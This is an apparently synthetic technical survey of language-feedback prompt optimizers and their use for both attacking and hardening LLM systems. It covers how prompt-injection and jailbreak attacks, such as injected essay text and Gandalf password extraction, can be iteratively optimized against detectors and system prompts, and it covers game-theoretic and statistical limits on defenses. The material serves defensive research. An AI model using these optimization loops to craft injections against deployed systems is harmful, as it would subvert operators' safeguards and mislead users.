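# Optimizing attack and defense prompts with language feedback, and whether the defenses generalize

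## How written criticism can improve a prompt, for attack or defense

A large language model takes in text and produces text in reply, and its output depends heavily on the wording of its instructions, or prompt. Writing good prompts by hand takes much trial and error, so researchers have handed part of the work to the models themselves. In a language-feedback optimizer, a language model criticizes a prompt's failures in words, a model rewrites the prompt accordingly, and the cycle repeats. Most published uses are ordinary tasks, such as classifying comments or solving arithmetic problems, but the procedure works on any text with a measurable effect. An attacker can use it to improve an input that makes an AI system misbehave, and the system's operator can use it to strengthen the instructions meant to prevent that. Because the operator has tuned the defense against one particular attacker,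 they still need to know whether it resists others.

### Security terms

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions an operator places before anything the model reads from users or outside sources. A bank, for instance, might tell its assistant to answer questions about accounts and never to disclose another customer's details. Hardening a system prompt means rewriting it or adding to it so that attacks succeed less often.

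A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids, such as giving dangerous advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as direct attacks because the attacker is the person using the system. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone else, who hides instructions in material the model will read to divert it from its user's task. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who tries to secure an interview by hiding text in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. Such attacks are possible because current models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and enforce no boundary between them.

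The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If 12 of 200 attempts get a bank's assistant to disclose a customer's details, the rate is 6%. The rate depends on how the aim is defined. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studied injections in student essays graded by a model. It counted an attack as successful if the attack escaped detection, and separately recorded how much of the possible grade increase the attack achieved. The first, unoptimized attacks escaped detection 97% of the time but achieved only 1% of the possible increase, so an attack can have a high success rate and still do little harm.

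Two further rates describe detectors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless inputs that it lets through. A detector that flags 90 of 100 injected essays and passes 95 of 100 harmless ones has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.95. Both rates are needed because a detector that flags everything has a perfect TPR but a TNR of 0.

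### The basic loop

A model M receives a prompt p and an input x and produces an output M(p, x), which a scoring function compares with the right answer. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest average score over the whole task, including unseen inputs, but the optimizer has only a sample to work with.

1. Run prompt p on a batch of examples with known answers.
2. Collect the errors E, the examples on which the output was wrong.
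3. Have a model write a critique g = C(p, E), which explains in words how p could have led to these errors.
4. Have a model rewrite the prompt in light of the critique: p′ = R(p, g). Most versions ask for several candidates.
5. Score the candidates, with the old prompt among them, on validation data, which are examples kept apart from the batch.
6. Keep the best and start again.

The cycle goes back to *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023), and a recent version, *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the same basic structure. One model can do every step, or a stronger model can write the critiques and rewrites for a weaker one. No step requires access to the model's weights, so the method suits both operators who rent a model from another company and attackers, who usually see only a system's replies.

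Optimizers differ most in steps 5 and 6. Some adopt every rewrite untested, while others, such as *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), are strict. *GEPA* scores a rewrite on a separate validation set only if it beats its parent on the batch, then returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

An invented example shows why the separate data matter. A software company wants a model to sort support tickets into three queues, and starts with the prompt "Sort this ticket into Billing, Technical or Account." On a batch of 20 tickets that staff have already sorted, the model gets 14 right. In four of the six errors, the customer mentions an invoice but wants help logging in to see it, and the model picks Billing where staff chose Account. The other two tickets report crashes during payment, and the model also puts them in Billing. The critique reads: "The prompt gives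 no rule for tickets that touch on two queues. The model goes by the topic, when it should go by the help needed." The rewrite p′ is: "Sort this ticket by the help the customer needs. Billing: a charge is wrong or a refund is due. Technical: the software fails. Account: the customer cannot log in or wants to change personal details."

With p′ the model gets 18 of the 20 tickets right. A second candidate, which adds one special rule for each of the six errors, gets all 20. On 50 validation tickets, the original prompt scores 36 (72%), p′ scores 43 (86%), and the prompt with six special rules scores 35 (70%), because its rules cause errors on tickets they do not fit. The loop therefore keeps p′. The 86% is probably slightly too high, since p′ was chosen using those same 50 tickets. A fair estimate needs a third set that played no part in the choice.

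### How far the critique resembles a gradient

Pryzant and colleagues called the critique a "gradient", and the name textual gradient has stuck. In numerical optimization a program adjusts a list of numbers θ to reduce a loss L(θ), a measure of error. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program steps the other way:

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here α is the step size. If the loss is smooth and α is small, then L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) − α‖∇L(θ)‖². The squared norm is never negative, so a small enough step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero.

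A critique indicates how to change a prompt. For example, "The prompt gives no rule for tickets that touch on two queues" points to one kind of edit out of countless possible ones. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that this helps. On three reasoning benchmarks, asking a model to rephrase the prompt brought no significant gain. Asking it to improve the prompt without showing it any errors helped on two of the three. Using critiques of actual outputs did significantly better than this blind improvement on two of the three.

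Written criticism has no equivalent of the step size in gradient descent. Pryzant and colleagues let the model decide how much to edit, and a rewrite may change one word or the whole prompt. A small edit can also have a large effect, so rewriting lacks gradient descent's guarantee that a small enough step will reduce the error. Xu and colleagues began with a prompt that scored 74.1% on a reasoning task. One rewrite, based on a failed example, raised accuracy to 88.9%, while another, based on an example the model had already answered correctly, cut it to 38.5%. When they kept refining on failures without checking the results, the prompt had grown past 1,000 tokens (word fragments) after 12 steps and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%.

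Their remedy is to score each rewrite by its improvement on hard examples minus λ times its regression on examples that the starting prompt handled correctly, with λ starting at 1.5 and rising slowly. In the ticket example, suppose p′ fixes 9 of the 14 validation errors but gets 2 of the 36 previously correct tickets wrong. Its score would be 9/14 − 1.5 × 2/36, or about 0.56, and any positive score is enough for acceptance. A defender needs a similar penalty, because a hardened prompt can easily make the model refuse requests it used to handle.

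The critique also doesn't require a differentiable loss, one whose slope a program can compute. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) describes differentiation and gradients as "a metaphor for textual feedback". Its method imitates the chain rule of calculus, which lets a program trace an error back through a series of operations. A model first comments on how the output should change, then uses that comment to suggest how the prompt should change. Neither comment is computed from a derivative, so the score can be anything, such as the result of a software test, another model's verdict, or whether an attack succeeded.

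*MAPGD* (2025) claims to prove a guarantee for a method that pools critiques from several agents, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof requires that the pooled critique align, on average, with the true direction of descent and that the variance of the updates stay bounded. The first condition assumes most of what is in doubt. It is unclear what the true direction of descent would be in a space of separate texts, and the experiments by Melcer and colleagues give reason to doubt that critiques follow anything like it.

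In their key test, Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the training data with incorrect ones. If critiques behaved like gradients, this should have pushed the prompt the wrong way, but they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three benchmarks. The result is firmer for runs that adopted every rewrite (30 per setting) than for runs with validation (5 per setting), where the test could have missed even a large effect. Their explanation is that optimized prompts mostly teach a model general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and seldom contain anything learned from a particular question. One successful prompt for logic puzzles instructed the model never to accept "unknown" prematurely because these puzzles always have definite answers. Some do not, but "unknown" was so rarely right that the instruction raised accuracy anyway.

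If optimizers mostly instil general habits, a hardened defense prompt might carry over fairly well to unfamiliar attacks. But a prompt can also score well by exploiting the make-up of the test data, and a sensible-sounding critique is not evidence that it hasn't. Direct evidence on overfitting is mixed. Melcer and colleagues saw no sign of it in 100 steps on 30 training examples, whereas Pryzant and colleagues, using older models, saw test scores peak after about three steps. Neither experiment included an opponent who could change the inputs.

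### Attacker and defender with the same loop

Turning the loop from defense to attack requires only a different score. Liu and colleagues run the same critique-and-rewrite module for both sides of the essay-grading task. The attacker's prompt is a passage for insertion into an essay, and its errors are the attempts that the detector caught or that failed to raise the grade. The defender's prompt is an instruction for detecting such passages, and its errors are the attacks it missed and the honest essays it flagged. With their default weights the two scores are:

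attack score = ½ ASR + ½ (share of the possible grade rise that the attack wins)

defense score = ½ TPR + ½ TNR

Under the second formula, a detector that flags either every essay or none scores 0.5, so a prompt must distinguish attacks from harmless inputs to score higher. Liu and colleagues also ask for separate critiques aimed at TPR and TNR, and dropping this separation made the final defense worse.

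When Pryzant and colleagues introduced the method, they included a defensive task, jailbreak detection, with 452 labeled messages in several languages. One of their examples shows how a critique can mislead a defender. The detector had missed a message on a particular harmful topic. The critique was that the prompt was too narrow, and the rewrite then changed the task from detecting jailbreaks in general to detecting that one topic. Validation is meant to reject such rewrites, but it can do so only if the validation data contain other kinds of attack.

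Let d be a defensive prompt from the set D of all those the operator could write, and a an attack from the set A of all those an attacker could make. ASR(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defense d. The defender's problem is then:

min over d in D of [ max over a in A of ASR(a, d) + λ(1 − TNR(d)) ]

The inner maximum represents an attacker who can see or probe the defense and picks the attack that works best against it. The outer minimum represents a defender who chooses the prompt whose worst case is least bad. The last term penalizes the defense for blocking harmless inputs. 1 − TNR(d) is the share of harmless inputs it blocks, and λ is the weight the operator gives to this penalty. The term isn't part of the attacker's objective, so the attacker and defender are opposed only over attacks.

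Suppose an operator must choose between two prompts and attackers have only two methods, one of which was used in tuning. With the first prompt, the tuning method succeeds 2% of the time and the other method 60%, and 1% of harmless inputs are blocked. With the second, the methods succeed 15% and 20% of the time, and 5% of harmless inputs are blocked. Each prompt's score is the higher attack success rate plus λ times the share of harmless inputs blocked, and lower is better. With λ = 1, the first prompt scores 0.60 + 0.01 = 0.61 and the second 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the second is better. An operator who looked only at the tuning method would compare 0.03 with 0.20 and choose the first. An operator who considered blocking customers much more harmful would also choose the first, since with λ = 20 the scores are 0.80 and 1.20.

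An optimizer cannot search all of A, so in practice it uses a finite subset, A₀, often one dataset or the output of one attacking model. Because A₀ is part of A, the worst result on A₀ is at most as bad as the true worst case for any defense. Many evaluations also report an average over A₀, which cannot exceed the worst result on A₀. Tuning a defense lowers the result measured on A₀ but does not necessarily lower the true worst case.

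### Three kinds of test

How much a good test result proves about a defense depends on where the attacks came from. A fixed-attack test uses attacks from the same source as the tuning attacks, and may reuse the same ones. A new-attack test uses attacks from a different source, made without knowledge of the defense. An adaptive test uses attacks optimized against the finished defense.

If a fixed-attack test repeats the items from the tuning run, a prompt that merely lists them can pass. Passing on held-out items shows that the prompt does more than list examples, but not how it performs when the source of the attacks changes. If every attack in the tuning data shares some incidental feature, a critique may focus on that feature and the rewrite may turn it into a rule. The rule then works perfectly on held-out attacks from the same source and fails on attacks that lack the feature. Liu and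 colleagues avoided this problem in their main evaluation. They tuned on attacks that the optimizer generated, then ran a fairly demanding new-attack test on 143 injected essays that students had submitted in a course at National Taiwan University. All of the essays had earlier received full marks undetected. When they tuned the defender against a static set of attacks instead of an evolving attacker, its TPR on unfamiliar attacks was lower.

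Testing a defense on new attacks still doesn't show how it holds up when attackers can respond to it. The students wrote their essays before the tuned detector existed. An attacker who faces the finished detector can put it into step 1 of the loop and use each failed attempt as an error for the next critique to explain. David C warns in particular against filters for known attacks, because an attack can be rephrased in infinitely many ways. The same objection applies to a system prompt that lists the signs of past attacks, though it may apply less to one that states a general principle.

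An attacker can succeed through repetition alone. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who learns from the failures should need fewer attempts.

An adaptive test comes closest to the inner maximum in the defender's problem, but reaches it only if the search finds the best attack. A weak search can even produce a lower success rate than a good collection of human-made attacks, so a defense that passes an adaptive test may still fail a new-attack test. NIST notes that evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can achieve. A successful adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists, but how much we can learn from a failed one depends on the effort behind it, so reports should state the attacker's budget with any success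 rate.

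## What theory predicts about tuned prompts and unseen attackers

A tuned defense's score usually overstates how well it works, even before any attacker adapts to it, because the optimizer chose the defense for that score. Statistical methods can estimate this error as long as the attacks at deployment resemble those in the tuning data. Once an opponent chooses the attacks, game theory is more useful.

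### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose an optimizer writes 50 system prompts, each of which truly stops 70% of attacks from some source. It scores each prompt on 20 attacks, and the scoring errors are independent. Any single prompt has only a 3.5% chance of stopping 18 or more of the 20, but there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 50 will. On average, the best-scoring prompt appears to stop 91%, an overstatement of 21 points due to selection bias. With 500 attacks per prompt, the typical scoring error is a fifth as large, and the best-scoring prompt appears to stop about 75%.

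A simple bound limits the damage. For one prompt, written in advance and tested on n independent attacks, the probability that the measured rate exceeds the true rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). For K such prompts, the probability that this happens to any of them is at most K times as large. Setting K·exp(−2nε²) equal to δ, the risk of error the operator will accept, and solving for ε gives:

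ε = √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of attacks stopped by each of the K prompts, including the winner, is at least its measured share minus ε. For 50 prompts and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.42 with 20 attacks and 0.083 with 500. A winner that scored 91% on 20 attacks therefore has a guarantee of only 49%. Reducing ε to 0.05 takes about 1,400 attacks. The number of prompts matters much less because it enters the bound through a logarithm. With 500 attacks, going from 50 prompts to 5,000 raises ε only from 0.083 to 0.107.

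Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors are correlated and the bias is usually smaller than in the example. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated this bias for GEPA and for SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a file of instructions for an agent. They simulated optimizers whose candidates were no better than the starting prompt and recorded the best candidate's apparent gain. With 50 validation problems in mathematics and 20 evaluations, the median gain from luck alone was 6.2 points. SkillOpt's actual gain was 6.0 points, which shrank to 0.4 on held-out problems. GEPA also gained 6.0 points in mathematics, but with 100 validation problems and only three candidates. Under those conditions, luck alone produced a gain of more than 4.9 points in just 5% of simulations. GEPA's gain held up on held-out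 problems, where accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

A large validation gain alone does not guarantee improvement on new questions. On a second model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the questions used for selection but lost 3.2 points on held-out ones.

### Why a validation set wears out

The bound requires the K prompts to be fixed before anyone looks at the validation attacks. The loop breaks this condition in its second round, because it derives each new prompt from an earlier one chosen for its validation score.

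Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set (data kept apart for checking) can mislead. They generated data with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Using a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each, they kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was above 63% because they had also used that set to choose the attributes.

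They also showed how to repair the guarantee by counting everything the analyst could have learned from the holdout set. To apply this to prompts, suppose an optimizer tests one prompt per round and learns only whether the validation set accepts it. Each answer can change which prompt it tries next, so 100 rounds could lead to almost 2¹⁰⁰ different prompts. With that number as K and 500 attacks, ε is 0.27, compared with 0.087 for 100 prompts written in advance. If the optimizer learns the exact score each time, ε rises to about 0.79, which makes the guarantee nearly useless. If it learns only accept or reject and the run ends at the fifth acceptance, ε falls to about 0.15, because far fewer sequences of answers are possible.

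These figures are upper bounds, and an optimizer may overfit much less, but they do show which practices are risky. GEPA, for instance, chooses which prompt to revise next based on candidates' results on each validation example, which gives the optimizer far more information than a single verdict would.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the holdout set. If a candidate scores about equally well on the training and holdout data, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If the scores diverge, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts the query against a limited budget. This prevented the false result in the experiment with random labels, but the settings were looser than the proof requires. For 100 queries, a budget of five and an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence,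 the theorem requires nearly seven million examples. An operator with a few hundred attacks would do better to set some aside and use them only once, at the end.

### Short, natural prompts

Another way around reuse is to prove a guarantee for every text the optimizer could write, so that it doesn't matter how the optimizer chose one. This makes K huge. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000²⁰ possible forms, which gives an ε of 0.47 with 500 attacks. At 100 tokens, ε exceeds 1 and the bound excludes nothing.

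Most of those texts are gibberish that no optimizer would propose. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, exploit this with a PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing any data, one gives each prompt p a prior probability P(p), here the probability that a language model would write it. The bound then charges a prompt for being improbable:

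ε = √((ln(1/P(p)) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

If the language model gives each token a probability of about 1/10, then with 500 attacks ε is 0.24 for a 20-token prompt, half the previous figure, and 0.49 for a 100-token prompt. A long list of odd exceptions therefore gives a larger ε than plain wording does.

Akinwande and colleagues tested the bound on prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, a large image collection, the bound put the error rate at no more than 31.9%, and the measured rate was 25.6%. They also ran a greedy prompt search on images with randomly changed labels. Training accuracy fell along with test accuracy, so the search could not simply memorize the false labels. The bound is valid only if CLIP never trained on these images, which outsiders cannot check.

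Unlike image collections, collections of attacks are often small. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report that this kind of bound is vacuous below about 1,000 examples unless the prior contains information about the task. They gave the language model a sentence describing the task, hate speech detection, and ran Pryzant and colleagues' optimizer on 150 to 300 examples. When the optimizer minimized the bound itself, it produced the prompt "Is this hate speech?", with a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and a measured test error of 11.2%. When it maximized accuracy alone, it produced a much longer question with fewer training errors (8.7% against 13.1%) but more test errors (14.1%). The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that brevity helps.

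Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that the number of training examples must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length if good results are to carry over to new examples for every possible model and task. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 100-token prompt can, in the worst case, encode the answers to about 200 examples and fail on nearly everything else. The proof relies on a specially constructed model, and ordinary models may behave far better. Still, adding a clause to a system prompt for every past attack increases the risk that it will fail on new ones.

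### The assumption an attacker breaks

All these bounds assume that the tuning attacks and the attacks the defense will later meet are independent draws from the same distribution. Independence is often the first assumption to fail, because an attacking model tends to produce variations on a few ideas, and a prompt that stops one variation will probably stop the rest. When n attacks fall into families of m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the effective sample size is about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If 500 attacks form ten families of 50 and ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 20 independent attacks, which puts the operator in the same position as at the start of this section, with a best prompt that seems to stop 91%.

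The assumption that tuning and deployment attacks come from the same distribution matters even more. Let P be the distribution of attacks used for tuning and Q the distribution at deployment. The success rates under P and Q can differ by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of attacks. If P and Q are similar, the success rates will be close. But an attacker who can probe the finished defense will choose Q to exploit the defense's weaknesses.

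Suppose a prompt stops 98% of attacks from P, and the 2% that succeed all share one feature. An attacker who finds that feature sends only attacks that have it and succeeds every time. Testing a million more attacks from P would measure the 2% more precisely but wouldn't lower this attacker's success rate. A new-attack test violates the same assumption, though less severely.

### Endless pursuit

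The obvious response is to retune the defense against the new attack, then retune the attack, and so on. AEGIS does this by optimizing an attack and a detector in turns. Whether this alternation makes progress depends on the structure of the game. In the invented example below, an operator has three prompts, each tuned against one attack, and the table gives the attack success rates.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
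|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-1 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Anti-2 | 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Anti-3 | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The operator starts with Anti-1. The attacker's best reply is attack 2, which succeeds 70% of the time. The operator switches to Anti-2, which cuts the rate to 10%. The attacker then moves to attack 3, the operator to Anti-3, the attacker to attack 1, and the operator back to Anti-1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each time the operator retunes, the measured success rate falls from 70% to 10%, which looks like a great improvement, but after three rounds the operator is using the original defense again.

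Real attackers can specialize in a similar way. *Foundation Model Self-Play*, a 2025 paper on strategies written by language models, evolved attackers for Gandalf, a game in which players try to extract a password from models with increasingly strict defenses. Attackers that beat levels 3 or 4 often failed on levels 5 and 6, and no attacker beat both 3 and 4. None beat level 7, which combines the defenses of levels 3 to 6. These results are evidence of specialization, but they don't show a complete cycle.

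### Keeping a pool of opponents

In fictitious play, each side replies to all of its opponent's past choices instead of only the latest one. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the frequencies with which the players use their options approach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the example, each prompt and each attack ends up being used a third of the time, and 40% of attacks succeed.

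The operator gets this benefit only by drawing a prompt at random for each request, because each of the three prompts has an attack that beats it 70% of the time. Tuning against a pool of attacks can also change which prompt the optimizer selects. Suppose the operator could write a fourth prompt that holds every attack to a 35% success rate. Tuning against only the latest attack would never select it, because one of the specialists holds that attack to 10%. Tuning against all three attacks equally would select it, because each specialist averages 40%.

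As *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) describes it, the double oracle algorithm starts with a pool of very few strategies for each side and computes the equilibrium of that small game. It then adds each side's best reply from the full game, and repeats until neither side has a better reply outside the pools. In the example, once the pools contain attacks 1 and 2 and their two specialists, the defender can mix the specialists so that each attack succeeds only 30% of the time. But attack 3, not yet in the pool, succeeds 60% of the time against this mixture. Adding attack 3 raises the equilibrium success rate to 50%. Adding Anti-3 then lowers the rate to 40%, and the process ends.

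Stopping early would have produced a falsely reassuring 30%. The algorithm always ends after finitely many steps, but *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that it can take exponentially many. It also needs exact best replies, which nobody can compute for prompts. Learning-based versions use approximate ones, as in *PoolFlip* (2025), which trains cyber defenders against a growing set of opponents. *Peer Pressure* (2026) likewise maintains populations of attackers and defenders. Such a search may stop because it failed to find a better reply, even though one exists.

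To save effort, a method can simulate only some pairings of attacker and defender and infer the results of the others from how the strategies behave in sample situations. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) proves that such a method can miss an attack that would do better than any attack in the equilibrium it computes.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

At the equilibrium of the example, no attack or mixture of attacks succeeds more than 40% of the time on average, even if the attacker knows the shares, as long as the random draw stays secret. None of the bounds in the earlier sections provides such a guarantee against an adaptive attacker. The guarantee covers only the attacks in the game and applies to each attempt separately, so an attacker can still succeed by trying repeatedly. The equilibrium can also leave the defender poorly protected if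 every available defense prompt is weak.

Two groups that train model weights have proved results that sound stronger. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. In their setup, a reward model judges safety and a bare refusal earns a reward of zero. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, object that this guarantees safety only in expectation. They use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to reply optimally to every possible prompt, and prove that every response the defender could give at such an equilibrium is safe.

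Both proofs require that the defender be free to refuse. A model that refused everything would be just as safe by these definitions, so the theorems do not establish whether a useful model can be safe. Any mistakes in the reward model also carry over to the guarantee. Both groups acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard or impossible to reach in practice.

### When words teach more than a score

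How quickly either side improves also depends on what it learns from each failure. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that tries actions and receives feedback in words but never sees its score. Their measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's score is still uncertain given the feedback on earlier ones.

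Their main example is a problem with L steps and S options per step, in which only a fully correct solution counts, as with a combination lock. The last column below gives the scale for a lock with six dials of ten digits each, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows with | Six dials, ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is right | Sᴸ | 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 60 |
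| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 6 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

They also prove that, by this measure, verbal feedback is never harder to learn from than a score if three conditions hold. The feedback must let the learner tell apart any two explanations of the task that imply different scores, the learner must be able to recognize when a comment contradicts an explanation, and the comments must favor the true explanation on average.

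The performance guarantee applies to HELiX, an algorithm that tracks many explanations at once and deliberately explores, but not to the ordinary critique-and-rewrite loop. Xu, Nie and colleagues conjecture that showing a model its history and asking for the next action has no such guarantee. Even for HELiX, the general bound on average loss per round shrinks only as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving the loss can take 16 times as many rounds.

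*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) models learning from feedback as finding K hidden requirements among H candidates. If feedback reveals only that a guess is wrong, the amount of search needed grows with H. If it identifies a missing requirement with probability p, the amount grows with K/p instead. This result assumes that feedback never includes a false requirement, but a critique can be wrong. In a code-breaking game with 3 true requirements among 60 candidates, feedback that identified missing requirements cut the average number of tests from 51 to 18 and raised the success rate from 74% to 99%.

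They then made half the hints false in a movie recommendation task. A method that tested each hint before adopting it still succeeded 60% of the time, while the best method that adopted hints immediately succeeded 8% of the time. This supports testing every rewrite, but the test must be reliable. In a related experiment, replacing a rule-based checker with a language model reduced success from 57% to 21%.

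It is unclear how much of this advantage prompt optimizers actually get. Melcer and colleagues found that wrong answers in the training data hardly hurt, which suggests that critiques often convey less about the task than these theorems assume. The theory also assumes that the correct answer does not change, but a critique of a failed defense may be accurate about the current attacker and out of date once that attacker has read the system's replies. A bare refusal gives an attacker little more than a score, while a refusal that explains which rule applied resembles the feedback in the second row of the table.

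### Predictions

The gap between a prompt's validation score and its score on fresh attacks from the same source should roughly halve when the number of independent validation attacks quadruples. The gap should widen as the optimizer reuses the same attacks over more rounds, and it should be larger for long prompts full of exceptions than for short general ones. Once the gap is small, adding more attacks from the same source should do little to improve results in an adaptive test.

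To test the effect of attacker variety, one could tune one defense on 500 attacks from a single model and another on 50 attacks from each of ten models, then test both against an eleventh. The second defense may look no better in validation, but it should do better against the new model. If it doesn't, the attackers may be more alike than they seem, or the optimizer may produce defenses that generalize even when tuned on a single attacker.

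Opponent pools should help only where there is something like a cycle, in which some later defense does worse than an earlier one against an old attacker. Researchers can check for this by saving every attacker and defender from a run and testing all the pairings. If there is a cycle, a defense tuned on the whole pool should have a better worst case across the saved attackers, but probably do slightly worse against the latest one. If each new defense also beats all the old attackers, a pool adds computation for little benefit. In either case, an attacker optimized against the finished defense should still outperform the saved ones, unless the pool already contains an attack close to the best possible.

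## Benchmark experiments on language models as optimizers

Benchmark experiments on ordinary tasks show where an optimizer's gains come from and how it behaves when the score it optimizes is flawed. They cannot show whether a defense would withstand an attacker, because no opponent reacts to the prompt in these tasks.

### Four methods

Pryzant and colleagues' 2023 method, ProTeGi, combines the basic loop with a search over many prompts. It keeps a small group of promising prompts, called the beam, and repeatedly expands it and selects a new beam from the results. To expand the beam, Pryzant and colleagues ran each prompt in it on 64 examples and collected the errors. For each group of four errors, a model wrote four critiques, edited the prompt once per critique and paraphrased each edited prompt twice, producing 12 new prompts. ProTeGi kept a random eight new prompts for each prompt in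 the beam, so a beam of four yielded 32 candidates, from which it selected the next four.

Testing all 32 on every example would be expensive. The selection stage therefore borrows from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each prompt is a machine, and each pull is a test on a random example. One strategy, successive rejects, drops the worst candidate after each phase and gives the others more tests. With n candidates and a budget of B tests, each candidate still in play has had nₖ tests by the end of phase k:

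nₖ = (B − n) / (h × (n + 1 − k)), rounded up, where h = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With four candidates and 100 tests, successive rejects gives every candidate 16 tests in the first phase. The three survivors reach a total of 21 each, and the last two reach 31. An equal split would give each candidate 25, so successive rejects compares the finalists a little more precisely within the same 100 tests, though with 31 tests each, chance can still easily affect which one scores higher.

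Yang and colleagues introduced OPRO later in 2023 in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. It doesn't use critiques. A model reads a list of earlier prompts with their scores and proposes new ones, which the program scores and adds to the list before repeating the process. In the earlier example of sorting support tickets, the list would show that one prompt scored 72% and another 86%, but would include no explanation for the difference. The model would have to infer what the better prompts have in common.

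TextGrad came out in 2024 and appeared in *Nature* in 2025. It passes critiques backward through a system with several steps. Suppose one model call writes a search query and a second call answers a question from the results. If the answer is wrong, a model first comments on the answer, then uses that comment to criticize the query, and finally uses the criticism of the query to suggest a change to the prompt behind it. For a single step with prompt θ, output ŷ and evaluation L, Melcer and colleagues write this imitation of the chain rule as:

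∂L/∂θ = (∂ŷ/∂θ) × (∂L/∂ŷ)

Both terms on the right are text, and the "multiplication" is another request to a model. According to *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks* (2025), the model that writes the critiques is typically stronger than the one doing the task, and critiques from successive rounds can be concatenated.

GEPA, from 2025, gives its critic more information, including the execution trace (a record of the system's intermediate reasoning, tool calls and outputs) and any text the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error message. A method that uses only scores would receive a zero in place of that message. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises them in rotation.

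GEPA chooses which candidate to revise by comparing candidates' results on each validation example. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only 4. GEPA rules out revising B, because A solves the same examples and one more. It then picks A or C at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each is best, so A has a 75% chance and C 25%. An optimizer that always revised the prompt with the best average would never return to C, although only C solves example 4. An optional step called Merge combines two candidates that have improved different prompts in the same system.

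MIPROv2 and SIMBA are also widely available optimizers. MIPROv2 generates possible instructions and worked examples for each prompt, then uses the scores of the combinations it has tried to decide which to try next. SIMBA looks for inputs on which repeated attempts get very different scores. It then either asks a model to write a rule based on how the better and worse attempts differ, or adds a successful attempt to the prompt as an example.

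### Gains over older methods and reinforcement learning

ProTeGi's original results are now mainly of historical interest. Pryzant and colleagues tested it with a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on four classification tasks, using 150 test examples per task and three runs. On average, ProTeGi improved the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by 15.3% over the starting prompt. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because they reported the best test score among the prompts in the final beam. On jailbreak detection, the full beam search reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for a version that revised only one prompt at a time and 0.80 for one that generated all its candidates in a single round.

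A comparison by Agrawal and colleagues made GEPA the usual reference point. It covered two models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, and six benchmarks. HotpotQA and HoVer require searching several documents, and AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math are mathematics tests. IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise constraints on its output. In PUPA, a trusted model must get help from an untrusted one without revealing private details.

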